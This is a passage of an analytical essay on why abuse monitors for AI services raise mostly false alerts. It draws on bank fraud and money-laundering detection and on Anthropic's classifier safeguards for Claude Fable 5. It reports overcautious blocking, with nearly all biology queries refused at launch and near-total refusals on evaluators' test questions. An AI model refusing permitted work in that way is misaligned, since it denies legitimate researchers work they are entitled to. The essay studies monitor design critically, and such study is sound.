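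The calculation only works if the second test wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate accounts that the first test has already flagged, and those accounts are not typical. Suppose the developers measured the 2% on legitimate accounts in general, so that the second test would flag about 200,000 of them on this service. If both tests react to technical vocabulary, those 200,000 may include all 99,990 accounts that the first test wrongly flagged. The second test then removes no false alerts but still discards 180 correct ones, so precision drops to 0.7%, lower than with the first test alone. If it removes half of the false alerts, precision is 1.4%. A second test that flags 2% of legitimate accounts overall could produce any of these results, including the 26%.

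Anthropic has used two stages like this in a classifier system. According to SC Media, the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, first used a probe of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then made the final decision on whatever the probe had flagged. The stages use different signals from the same conversation. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" (the standard catalogue entries for publicly known software flaws), frequently set off the safeguards. This was one team's experience and doesn't show which stage was at fault, but it suggests that both stages could flag ordinary technical vocabulary.

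A second test is more useful if it relies on evidence that the first one didn't use. If the first scored the text of requests, the second might check whether the account shares a payment card with accounts already banned for fraud, which an honest researcher's vocabulary doesn't affect. Whatever evidence the second test uses, the provider should measure its error rates on accounts that the first test has flagged, since it will be run only on those.

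A provider has the same problem if it counts suspicious features and flags any account with enough of them. Pollanen considers a system with 1,000 yes-or-no indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators, chosen in advance, is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 or more of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and about 0.023% of innocent people match at least 15, which would produce 226 false alerts in a city of a million.

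This assumes that the indicators are independent. If they are not, the average number of matches stays the same, but more people have far more than the average. The overnight virus search is a small example, since automation alone made it unusual in several ways. By Pollanen's rough approximation, a year of daily observations of habits that last about a month is equivalent to only about six independent observations.

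### Who gets the false alerts

A false positive rate of 1% is an average, and the risk is rarely the same for every customer. Suppose that 50,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to security researchers, and that the detector flags 20% of them. Those accounts produce 10,000 false alerts, a tenth of the total, although they are only 0.5% of legitimate accounts. The other 9,949,000 legitimate accounts produce the remaining 89,990, a rate of 0.9%. An honest researcher is therefore about 22 times as likely to be flagged as another honest customer.

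Alerts about security researchers can be correct more often than other alerts, even if the detector flags many honest researchers. If 200 of the 1,000 abusive accounts also do security work, and the detector catches 90% of them, this group produces 180 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. Its precision is therefore 1.8%, compared with 0.8% elsewhere, but the detector has also flagged a fifth of the honest researchers. For each large group of users, a provider needs to know both the precision, which describes the analysts' work, and the share of honest users flagged, which describes the burden on customers.

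Raising the threshold can make the imbalance in false alerts between groups worse, even as the total falls. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each indicator matches 0.5% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second, where the authorities collect more data. This fourfold difference produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts, with about 1,400 in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second. If the system required five matches, the same formula gives about 17 and 5,300. The total falls by more than four fifths, but nearly everyone still flagged lives in the second neighbourhood. Pollanen found a milder version of this pattern in census data, where a group with 2% of the people received 17% of the false alerts at a high threshold.

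Pollanen did not test the model on a working surveillance system, but the mechanism should apply to any score that adds up unusual features. If a provider raises its threshold to reduce false alerts, most customers will benefit, but those whose legitimate work is most unusual may notice little change.

An average alert rate can be much lower than the rate for some kinds of work. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic's own apps fell back to a less capable model. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all kinds of users and includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so the practitioner in SecurityBrief was wrong to call it a false positive rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that one evaluator, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. Another,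 Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

Those were test questions rather than customers' requests, and the concentration was partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would catch many legitimate users. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If biology had accounted for, say, 1 percentage point of the 5%, this large improvement for biologists would have lowered the overall average only from 5% to about 4.2%.

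### A classifier with no false positives

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts, which avoided exposing customers' conversations or classified information. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and produced no false positives. The lack of false positives is striking because, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted,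 providers can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

How much that score proves depends on the number of harmless prompts in the test. Anthropic did not publish this number, but its other results imply it. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly and made no mistakes on harmless ones, so the 3.8% it got wrong were all concerning prompts. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so they made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the test, leaving 27% harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 80 were harmless.

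If there are no errors in n independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the true error rate, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this means p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

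With 80 harmless prompts, the limit is 3/80, or nearly 4%. Suppose customers have 100,000 legitimate conversations and 10 concerning ones on nuclear topics in a month. At a false positive rate of 4%, the classifier would raise 4,000 false alerts and nine or ten correct ones, a precision of about 0.2%. At a rate of zero, precision would be 100%, and the test can't rule out either rate. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.009%, the level needed in the 10-million-account example, a provider would need to test about 33,000 legitimate cases without a false positive.

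The test measured the detection rate much better than the false positive rate. A result of 94.8% on about 220 concerning prompts puts the true detection rate for prompts of that kind between roughly 91% and 97%. But when abuse is rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, so the concerning prompts, which made up most of the test, were less useful for predicting precision than benign ones would have been.

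Doctors have met the same problem with screening tests. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a baby, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder found in about 1 in 250,000 newborns. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 earlier babies. The probability that Casey had the disorder was 100% if the test's false positive rate was zero, but 1.7% if the rate was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit under the rule of three, and that range was too wide to be much use.

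They narrowed it by adding what they already believed about such tests. They started with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and gave that estimate about as much weight as if they had seen one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding 13,000 tests with no false positives lowered the rate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% probability of having the disorder. Other reasonable starting points gave rates of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, or probabilities of about 0.9% and 11%. The answer still depended on judgement, but under all of these estimates the result was probably a false alarm, and follow-up tests confirmed that it was.

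If someone started from the same estimate for the nuclear classifier, 80 clean results would lower it only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,080. When the rate is this low, 80 prompts are too few to change even a weakly held estimate much.

### When people start asking about something else

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later cases. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons back into the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about these events. Anthropic cleared them with hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. Anthropic still thought the classifier had performed well, and reported that the classifier had caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Those catches are evidence about detection,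 but Anthropic did not publish the number of false flags or the number of legitimate conversations screened, so nobody outside the company can calculate a false positive rate for real use.

More synthetic prompts would not necessarily have prevented this, because their writers could not know what would be in the news. Axelsson suspected a similar weakness in a large test of intrusion detectors run for DARPA, a US military research agency. The organisers introduced new attacks in the final test, and detection rates fell sharply. False alarm rates did not rise, but he conjectured that this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same. The test would then have contained no new harmless traffic to show whether a detector's model of normal use was too narrow. An anomaly monitor most needs to pass a test on new harmless use, so a provider has to include legitimate work that appeared after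 the detector's training data ended.

False alerts caused by news also come in bursts. A detector that averages 100 false alerts a day may send 20 on most days and several thousand after a war breaks out or a new model is released. A provider that hires only enough analysts to handle the average will fall behind during these bursts.

Software can warn a provider that traffic has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a detector monitored the inputs to four safety classifiers for such changes. It detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised an alarm in 5.6% of comparison runs where nothing had shifted. An alarm means that the provider's measured false positive rate may be out of date, but it doesn't show what the new rate is.

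### When nobody knows the base rate

A provider can estimate the base rate of familiar abuse from past investigations, but there are none for a new kind of abuse. The table varies only the number of abusive accounts. It uses the same detector as the 10-million-account example and the same second test, with its 80% and 2% rates.

| Abusive accounts | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Precision after second test |
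|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% | 97% |
| 800,000 | 720,000 | 92,000 | 89% | 99.7% |

The last row uses the 8% base rate in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict a language model's harmful behaviour. In its worked example, a detector catches 90% of malicious queries and flags 10% of the others, and at that base rate only 44% of the flagged queries would be malicious. The 8% was an estimate for malicious queries of every kind, so it is far too high for one new form of abuse that a few people have just invented. The first three rows are more realistic for such a case, and they still differ a hundredfold in precision.

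A provider can't tell which row it is in from the number of alerts unless it knows its false positive rate extremely precisely. As the number of abusive accounts rises from 10 to 1,000, total alerts rise only from about 100,009 to 100,890, which is less than 1%. A true false positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would alone add about 10,000 alerts.

Reviewing a random sample of accounts is more direct, but the rule of three also applies. If analysts study 10,000 random accounts and find no abuse of the new kind, the base rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 accounts across the service. To rule out more than 100 such accounts, they would have to study 300,000 and find no abuse. They would also have to recognise the abuse, which is difficult if nobody has described it yet.

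Analysts can measure precision with less work by reading a sample of the alerts, which doesn't require knowing the base rate. But if precision is 0.9%, analysts who read 100 alerts have about a 40% chance of finding no abuse. They might then switch off a detector that was catching 900 abusive accounts. The base rate can also change while they read. If 10 people are using a new method in its first week and 1,000 are using it two months later, precision rises from 0.009% to 0.9% without any change to the detector. A provider that judged the detector by its first week's alerts would have rejected it before it became useful.

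## What fraud detection shows about false alarms

Banks have had the same problem for decades. They look for a few crimes among hundreds of millions of payments, and most of their alerts are wrong. Some banks have let researchers publish the numbers, which AI providers have rarely done. Most published systems learned from labelled examples of past crime, so they are better evidence about handling alerts than about finding new kinds of abuse.

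### A 54% cut in false positives

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, worked with the Spanish bank BBVA on about 900 million card transactions from roughly three years. Their software computed more than 200 features for each transaction, many based on the card's history, such as its average payment and the usual time between purchases. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then scored the transaction.

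The test compared the model's results with the scores from BBVA's existing system on 1.852 million transactions the model had not seen. Each system had to catch about 89% of the fraud.

| | False positives | Missed frauds | Cost of false positives | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing scores | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,000 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,000 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
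| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €184,000 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

The well-known 54% reduction is the drop in false positives from 289,124 to 133,254. The first threshold cut false positives by 81%, but it would have cost the bank more overall because the frauds it missed were larger, even though it missed only about 500 more than BBVA's scores did. Wedge and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by the size of the payment, accepting more false positives so that large payments would set off alerts more easily.

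The ranking of the three thresholds depends on what a false positive costs. The cost estimate counts only the fee the bank would lose if half of the wrongly declined sales went to another card, about €1.10 per false positive under the existing scores. It leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's trouble. If each false positive also cost other people €6, the first threshold would have been the cheapest.

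This test used past data, and the team had not yet run its planned live trials. All the transactions came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point, and about 2.3% were fraudulent, compared with 0.014% in the full dataset. About 22% of the new model's alerts in the test were right. If it made errors at the same rates on all of BBVA's cards, only about 1 alert in 600 would be right. The 54% is still a fair comparison of the two systems on the same payments, but it doesn't predict how many alerts BBVA's staff would find to be correct.

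The most useful number for AI monitoring, which is not in the table, is the 162,302 false positives raised at the first threshold by a version of the model that used only the details of each payment, without the card's history. Adding the history removed two thirds of them at about the same detection rate.

### What investigators learn from alerts

Wedge and colleagues had years of fraud reports to learn from, but a bank running a detector day to day finds out about recent fraud slowly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the process at a partner company. Software ranks the day's payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were theirs. The company waits to see whether cardholders dispute any of the other payments. After a set period, such as a month, it treats every undisputed payment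 as genuine, so a fraud that nobody noticed becomes a training example of honest spending.

The wait is usually days rather than months. In the working system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of fraudulent cards were out of use within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the blind period and warns that fraudsters use it to change tactics while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

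Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured what the delay costs, using nearly 55 million online payments from 2014 and 2015. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, and counted how many of the 100 were really fraudulent:

| What the classifier learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Labels that arrived a week late | 25 |
| Late labels and investigators' findings, mixed together | 25 |
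| Correct labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 30 |
| Investigators' findings only | 32 |
| Two classifiers, one for late labels and one for findings, averaged | 37 |

With immediate labels, the fraud detector would have found about five more fraudulent cards per 100. Investigators' findings helped even more, as long as the far more numerous late labels didn't outweigh them.

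But given one random fraud and one random genuine payment, the classifier that learned only from investigators' findings scored the fraud higher 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the classifier that used late labels. Investigators only see payments that the software has already flagged as suspicious, so their findings contain little information about the rest. Learning from those findings makes a detector better at ranking the payments it scores highest, but worse at judging the others.

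A standard statistical correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this, and the result dropped from 32 cards to 26. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave them the least weight, although the classifier most needed to learn from them. The same correction worked when they instead picked payments at random from those above €500. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the general rule. If the delay is unrelated to the model or the true answer, late labels only make a performance estimate out of date. If the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased. An AI provider that investigates only its alerts has this bias.

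Alert precision also rose and fell with the amount of fraud. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A team that tried one detector in October and another in February could easily have credited the second detector with an improvement that came from the increase in fraud.

### How often banks decline honest payments

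Official statistics on card fraud are good. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) reports that fraud made up 0.028% of the value of payments made in 2021 with cards issued in the euro payments area. That was €1.53 billion out of €5.40 trillion, according to the ECB's full report. Figures for legitimate payments that banks wrongly decline are much less reliable, and the commonly quoted ones come mostly from research firms and companies that sell payment services.

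The research firm Javelin publicised a widely repeated set of estimates in *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015). Wedge and colleagues cite Javelin for $118 billion in wrongly blocked sales, compared with $9 billion in real card fraud. These amounts are not comparable, because a shop that loses a sale still has the goods and many customers simply pay another way, whereas the fraud figure is money lost. Javelin also found that 32% of shoppers whose cards were declined stopped buying from that merchant entirely, which is more telling if its survey was sound.

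Other quoted figures conflict unless they refer to different things. Wedge and colleagues quote false positive rates of 10 to 15% and an estimate that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year. If 10 to 15% of all payments were wrongly declined, someone who makes 300 payments a year would have at least 30 declined. The second estimate implies about 1 wrong decline in 1,600 payments, if everyone makes 300 a year and the declines happen at random. The 10 to 15% must therefore be a share of something narrower than all payments.

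The 11% figure may have changed meaning as people repeated it. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, reported that 11% of US firms' online payments failed, a figure that includes failures unrelated to suspected fraud. *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, a post on Finextra, gives 11% as the share of US online transactions that are "falsely declined", crediting a payment company's blog.

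More recent sources haven't settled the matter. BPC's *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026), a press release from a company that sells fraud detection, concedes that banks rarely measure what false declines cost them. A 2026 merchant survey promoted by Visa found that false positives were still rising while fraud fell for a second year.

### Asking the customer

A cardholder's legitimate spending can look like fraud when they travel or make a large purchase. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) describes a fictional customer, Emily, who gets a bonus and tries to buy an electric car. Her bank declines the payment because it is far outside her usual pattern, and she pays another way. Visa also claims that after more than three declines, customers are 2.5 times less likely to use the card again. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 to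 a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent. A tourist might trigger it by buying dinner abroad just after paying a website based in their home country.

Card issuers handle such cases by treating the payment separately from the account. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a rule can refuse a payment but does not deactivate the card. Investigators phone the cardholder about suspicious payments that went through, and block the card only if they find fraud. Under this system, Emily could have taken the car home after answering one question about the payment.

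Checking with the customer can also be automated. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a field test in which a large international app flagged 12,474 transactions over three months and asked the customers to verify their payment method instead of refusing the payments. About 61% passed, and only 12 of those 7,612 payments later led to a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller. Refusing every flagged payment would have stopped those 12 known frauds but turned away roughly 7,600 honest customers.

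However, another 4,862 transactions failed the challenge, and the app did not report how many of those customers were honest. Some honest customers may have given up or had trouble with the check. The 12 would also exclude any victims who never noticed a charge.

European law now requires a check of this kind for many payments. It is called strong customer authentication, and the customer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The ECB reported a 12% fall in fraud on payments made without the physical card after the rule came in. Other things also changed during those years, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

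### How many money-laundering alerts lead to a report

Money launderers disguise the origin of criminal money, often by moving it through ordinary bank accounts. Banks must watch for this and report suspicious customers to the authorities. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) points out that laundering has no direct victims, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud. Banks also get little feedback on their reports.

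The best numbers on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large US banks. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. The true share of alerts that led to a report was probably lower. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, notes that the alerts covered only money laundering, while the reports also covered fraud.

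Banks clear most alerts quickly and open cases on the rest. FinCEN, citing the same survey, says 13 of the banks filed reports on 42% of their cases. If that rate held for all 19 banks, they would have opened about 1.5 million cases, and reviewers would have cleared roughly nine in ten alerts without opening a case. That fits a 2010 survey by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, in which less than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation.

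Individual datasets give similar figures. Jensen and Iosifidis describe one US institution that reported 34 of 6,113 alerts, or 0.6%, and another bank whose staff judged 3% of 500,000 flagged transactions to be truly suspicious. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, from the software vendor Sanction Scanner, cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group that put the share of alerts leading to a report at 2 to 4%.

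Some of the 96% of alerts may have been about real laundering, which a reviewer can dismiss after a few minutes because the payments look ordinary. A report, in turn, records a suspicion rather than a crime. Banks that kept track said that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports. The others can still be useful. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that more than 72% of staff at six federal agencies used bank reports in investigations. But with so little follow-up, banks seldom learn which of their suspicions were correct. FinCEN has surveyed law enforcement agencies about its products, including its database of these reports, but GAO found that only 2 to 10% responded.

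### Where the figure of 90 to 95% comes from

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017) credits the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC. We found no sample, method or definition behind PwC's figure.

Later papers give higher numbers. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites a range of 95 to 98% from Lannoo and Parlour, and Jensen and Iosifidis cite a source for "over 98%". The Bank Policy Institute's survey supports a similar number, but only for alerts that did not lead to a report. Calling them all false assumes that the reviewers were always right not to report them.

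The figure can also make new systems look better than they are. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) compares a model with false positives below 3% to rule-based systems with false positives above 95%. The two numbers can't be compared if the first is a false positive rate and the second is the share of alerts that are wrong.

Results with a clearer baseline are more modest. The same review describes a two-stage method that reduced alerts by 5.4% without losing detections. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51%, but it missed 20% of suspicious cases.

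Anomaly detection has done poorly in these tests. Jensen and Iosifidis describe an experiment on bitcoin transactions in which seven unsupervised methods, including isolation forest and local outlier factor, all performed substantially worse than a random forest trained on labels. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a test on simulated laundering in which adding anomaly and reconstruction scores to a trained classifier reduced alerts from 72 to 65. False alarms fell from eight to six, but true detections also fell, from 64 to 59. Both experiments support using trained classifiers for familiar kinds of abuse, though neither was designed to test whether anomaly detection could find a scheme unlike anything in the labels.

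### When banks drop whole groups of customers

Some honest customers often set off alerts. Money transmitters, which send migrants' earnings to their families, make many transfers to countries that banks consider risky, and so do some charities. Suppose such an account earns a bank $1,000 a year and sets off 30 alerts, each of which costs $40 in analyst time. The bank spends $1,200 checking the alerts, so it loses $200 a year on the customer even if every alert is false.

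Many banks have responded by closing accounts or refusing to open them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) reported that 80% of banks along the southwest US border limited or did not offer services to customers considered high-risk for money laundering. In a separate GAO survey, 40 of 86 banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to laundering between 2014 and 2016. Some of these customers had not supplied information the banks needed, but RegReport's *Regulators should improve AML exam procedures related to money transmitters* (2019) also lists the cost of compliance as a common reason. The Congressional Research Service's *De-Banking/De-Risking* adds that transmitters' low margins may make them unprofitable customers for banks.

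GAO found that nonprofits sending money to high-risk countries had also faced closed accounts and delayed or refused transfers, which can hold up aid after a disaster or during a war. Subramanian-Montgomery's summary for a network of charities lists cost, reputational risk and regulatory scrutiny among the banks' reasons. Banks might therefore have dropped these customers even if checks had been cheaper.

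The withdrawal also pushed some money to where banks couldn't monitor it. RegReport's *Treasury urged to look at shifting remittance flows* (2018) describes GAO's interviews with 12 money transmitters serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All had lost banking relationships, and nine had started moving money outside the banking system, for example by cash courier, which leaves no bank records.

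An AI provider could make the same choice about security researchers or virologists, and Anthropic did so temporarily when it blocked almost all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5. A researcher who gives up on the provider can run an open-weight model on private hardware, where no provider keeps a log. The provider would then have better alert statistics but know less about how people use AI in the riskiest fields.

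### Why money laundering is the closer comparison

Card fraud is an appealing model for AI monitoring because its methods are mature and its results are measurable. But it is unusually easy to check:

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Abuse by an AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complains | The cardholder | Usually nobody | Often nobody |
| Who is the suspect | Someone other than the cardholder | The customer | The customer |
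| When the truth emerges | Mostly within weeks | Often never | Often never |
| Loss from one missed case | Limited by the card | Hard to price | From trivial to catastrophic |
| What proof of identity settles | Whether the payment is genuine, in most cases | Who the customer is, but not where the money came from | Who the user is, but not what the work is for |

The comparison with cards holds for stolen AI accounts. The owner knows whether the strange activity was theirs. If it wasn't, they want it to stop and will probably object to the bill. A provider can therefore pause the activity, ask the owner about it, and expect an honest answer.

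Asking the account holder resolves much less when that person may be the abuser. Someone planning an attack can confirm their name, phone number and card as easily as a vaccine researcher can. Identity checks still make it harder to return after a ban and give investigators something to look up, but passing one is little evidence of what the work is for. A provider that copied the app's test and counted complaints from the customers who passed would also find very few, because abusers don't report themselves.

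For the same reason, a provider can't assume an account is legitimate because nobody has complained about it. Card companies can treat undisputed payments as genuine and nearly always be right, because most victims eventually read their statements. If an AI provider labelled every uninvestigated account as legitimate, it would train its next detector to ignore whatever abuse the current one misses. The bias that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found should be worse for AI abuse, since late complaints will correct less of it.

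Their finding that fresh investigations are more useful than a mass of old labels should also apply to AI monitoring, at least for abuse that analysts can recognise. Using an account's history should also help, but it probably won't bring the same two-thirds reduction, because a customer's spending is much more repetitive than a researcher's questions. The banks' practice of clearing most alerts quickly and saving full investigations for the rest also makes sense for a provider with many more alerts than analysts.

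The 4% partly reflects how hard laundering is to spot and partly what banks are punished for. Regulators can fine a bank for missing laundering, while a false alert mostly just takes up an analyst's time, so banks have good reason to set their thresholds low. An AI provider with different incentives could choose fewer alerts and higher precision if it accepted missing more abuse. CrowdStrike's 13% suggests that a figure above 4% is possible in security work.

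AI providers also have some advantages over banks. They can read conversations, and they can usually tell a customer what looked suspicious and ask for an explanation. Banks can't tell customers this because they aren't allowed to disclose information about their alerts. A provider will still have to check the explanation, because a dishonest customer will have prepared one.

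## How to weigh the cost of false alarms against missed abuse

The bank BBVA could put a value in euros on both false alarms and missed fraud. An AI provider has to weigh a week of work that a virologist loses to a false alarm against a small chance that missed abuse leads to an epidemic, and most of the harm in either case would fall on others.

### Who pays for each error

| Who | When the provider blocks legitimate work | When the provider misses abuse |
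|---|---|---|
| The customer | Loses time or a whole project | Gains whatever the abuse brings in |
| Other people | May wait longer for a treatment or a security fix | May lose money, data or, at worst, their lives |
| The provider | Loses income and spends time on complaints | Pays for an investigation, and may face bad publicity or government action |

Complaints are a poor guide to the harm from false alarms and missed abuse. A blocked engineer knows what happened and can complain publicly. But the victim of a break-in often doesn't know which AI model the intruder used, and a patient can't know that a drug would have arrived sooner if a researcher hadn't been blocked.

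A block can also cost the customer money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has produced any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If a less capable model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too. Cybersecurity blocks at the same stage are free. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories it bills for, which implies that it wrongly blocks security work at a higher rate.

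### Choosing the cheapest action

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for decisions like these, which is to estimate how probable each possibility is and then take the action with the lowest expected cost. The costs can be money, wasted time, or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all in the same units.

In a hypothetical example, a provider can respond to an unusual account by just logging it, asking the customer a question, or banning it. Asking prevents half the loss from abuse.

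| Action | Cost if the customer is legitimate | Cost if the customer is an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 200 |
| Ask | 2 | 100 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the customer is an abuser, the expected costs are:

- log only: 200p
- ask: 2(1 − p) + 100p
- ban: 100(1 − p)

At a 10% probability of abuse, the expected cost is 20 for logging, 11.8 for asking and 90 for banning, so the provider should ask. Logging and asking have equal expected costs when the probability p is 2/102, or about 2%, and asking and banning do when p is 98/198, or about 49%. The provider should therefore only log below 2%, ask between 2% and 49%, and ban above 49%. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, an account that the first test flagged had a 0.9% chance of abuse, so the provider would only log it. An account that both tests flagged had a 26% chance, so the provider would ask.

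Without the option of asking, the threshold for a ban would be lower. When correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's formula for two actions reduces to

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Here the threshold for a ban is 100/300, or 33%, so it can be right to ban a customer who is probably innocent. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

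Asking helps more when the question is better at separating abusers from honest customers. If asking stopped 90% of the loss, the provider would not ban anyone until the probability of abuse reached 83%. If abusers could answer as convincingly as honest customers, asking would never be worthwhile, and the ban threshold would return to 33%.

The rule needs a probability of abuse, and an anomaly score is not one. An isolation forest score of 0.76 doesn't mean a 76% chance of abuse. Even a classifier that outputs probabilities may need correcting, because its results depend on how common abuse was in its training data. Elkan shows how to adjust them to a different base rate, provided that abusive and legitimate cases each look the same as they did in training. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives an account a 90% chance of being abusive, or odds of 9 to 1. On a service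 where 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Without this correction, a provider would ban an account that it should only log.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An analyst could easily count a delayed vaccine twice, as a cost of blocking the use and as a lost benefit of allowing it.

### When the possible loss is enormous

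Suppose the loss from leaving an abuser alone is 1,000,000 instead of 200, and nothing else changes. Banning then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of abuse is above about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,100. Logging alone is enough only below 1 in 250,000.

With the same detector and customers, the 0.9% alert that justified no more than a log entry is now about 45 times over the threshold for a ban. The provider would ban all 100,890 flagged accounts, of which 99,990 are legitimate. Those wrongful bans would cost about 10 million units, compared with a loss of 900 million from the 900 abusers. If the loss per abuser were 2,000,000 and the provider had no detector, the lowest-cost action would be to ban all 10 million customers, which amounts to not releasing the model.

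This calculation wrongly assumes that every abuser would do the same enormous harm. Most abusers send spam or commit fraud, and very few could start an epidemic. In Elkan's example of card payments, the cost of a mistake can vary with the size of the payment. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was genuine. Approving it loses the full amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% if it was genuine. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

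An AI provider can set a very low threshold for acting on suspected help with pathogens and a much higher one for bulk email. An outlier detector can't do this alone, because a person or other software first has to work out what the account is doing. A provider that assumes the worst possible loss for every outlier will ban legitimate users, such as laboratories that run agents overnight.

### Fable 5's safety margin

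Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and blocked almost all biology queries. It used trained classifiers, not outlier detectors, but a provider using either has to decide how many honest users to block.

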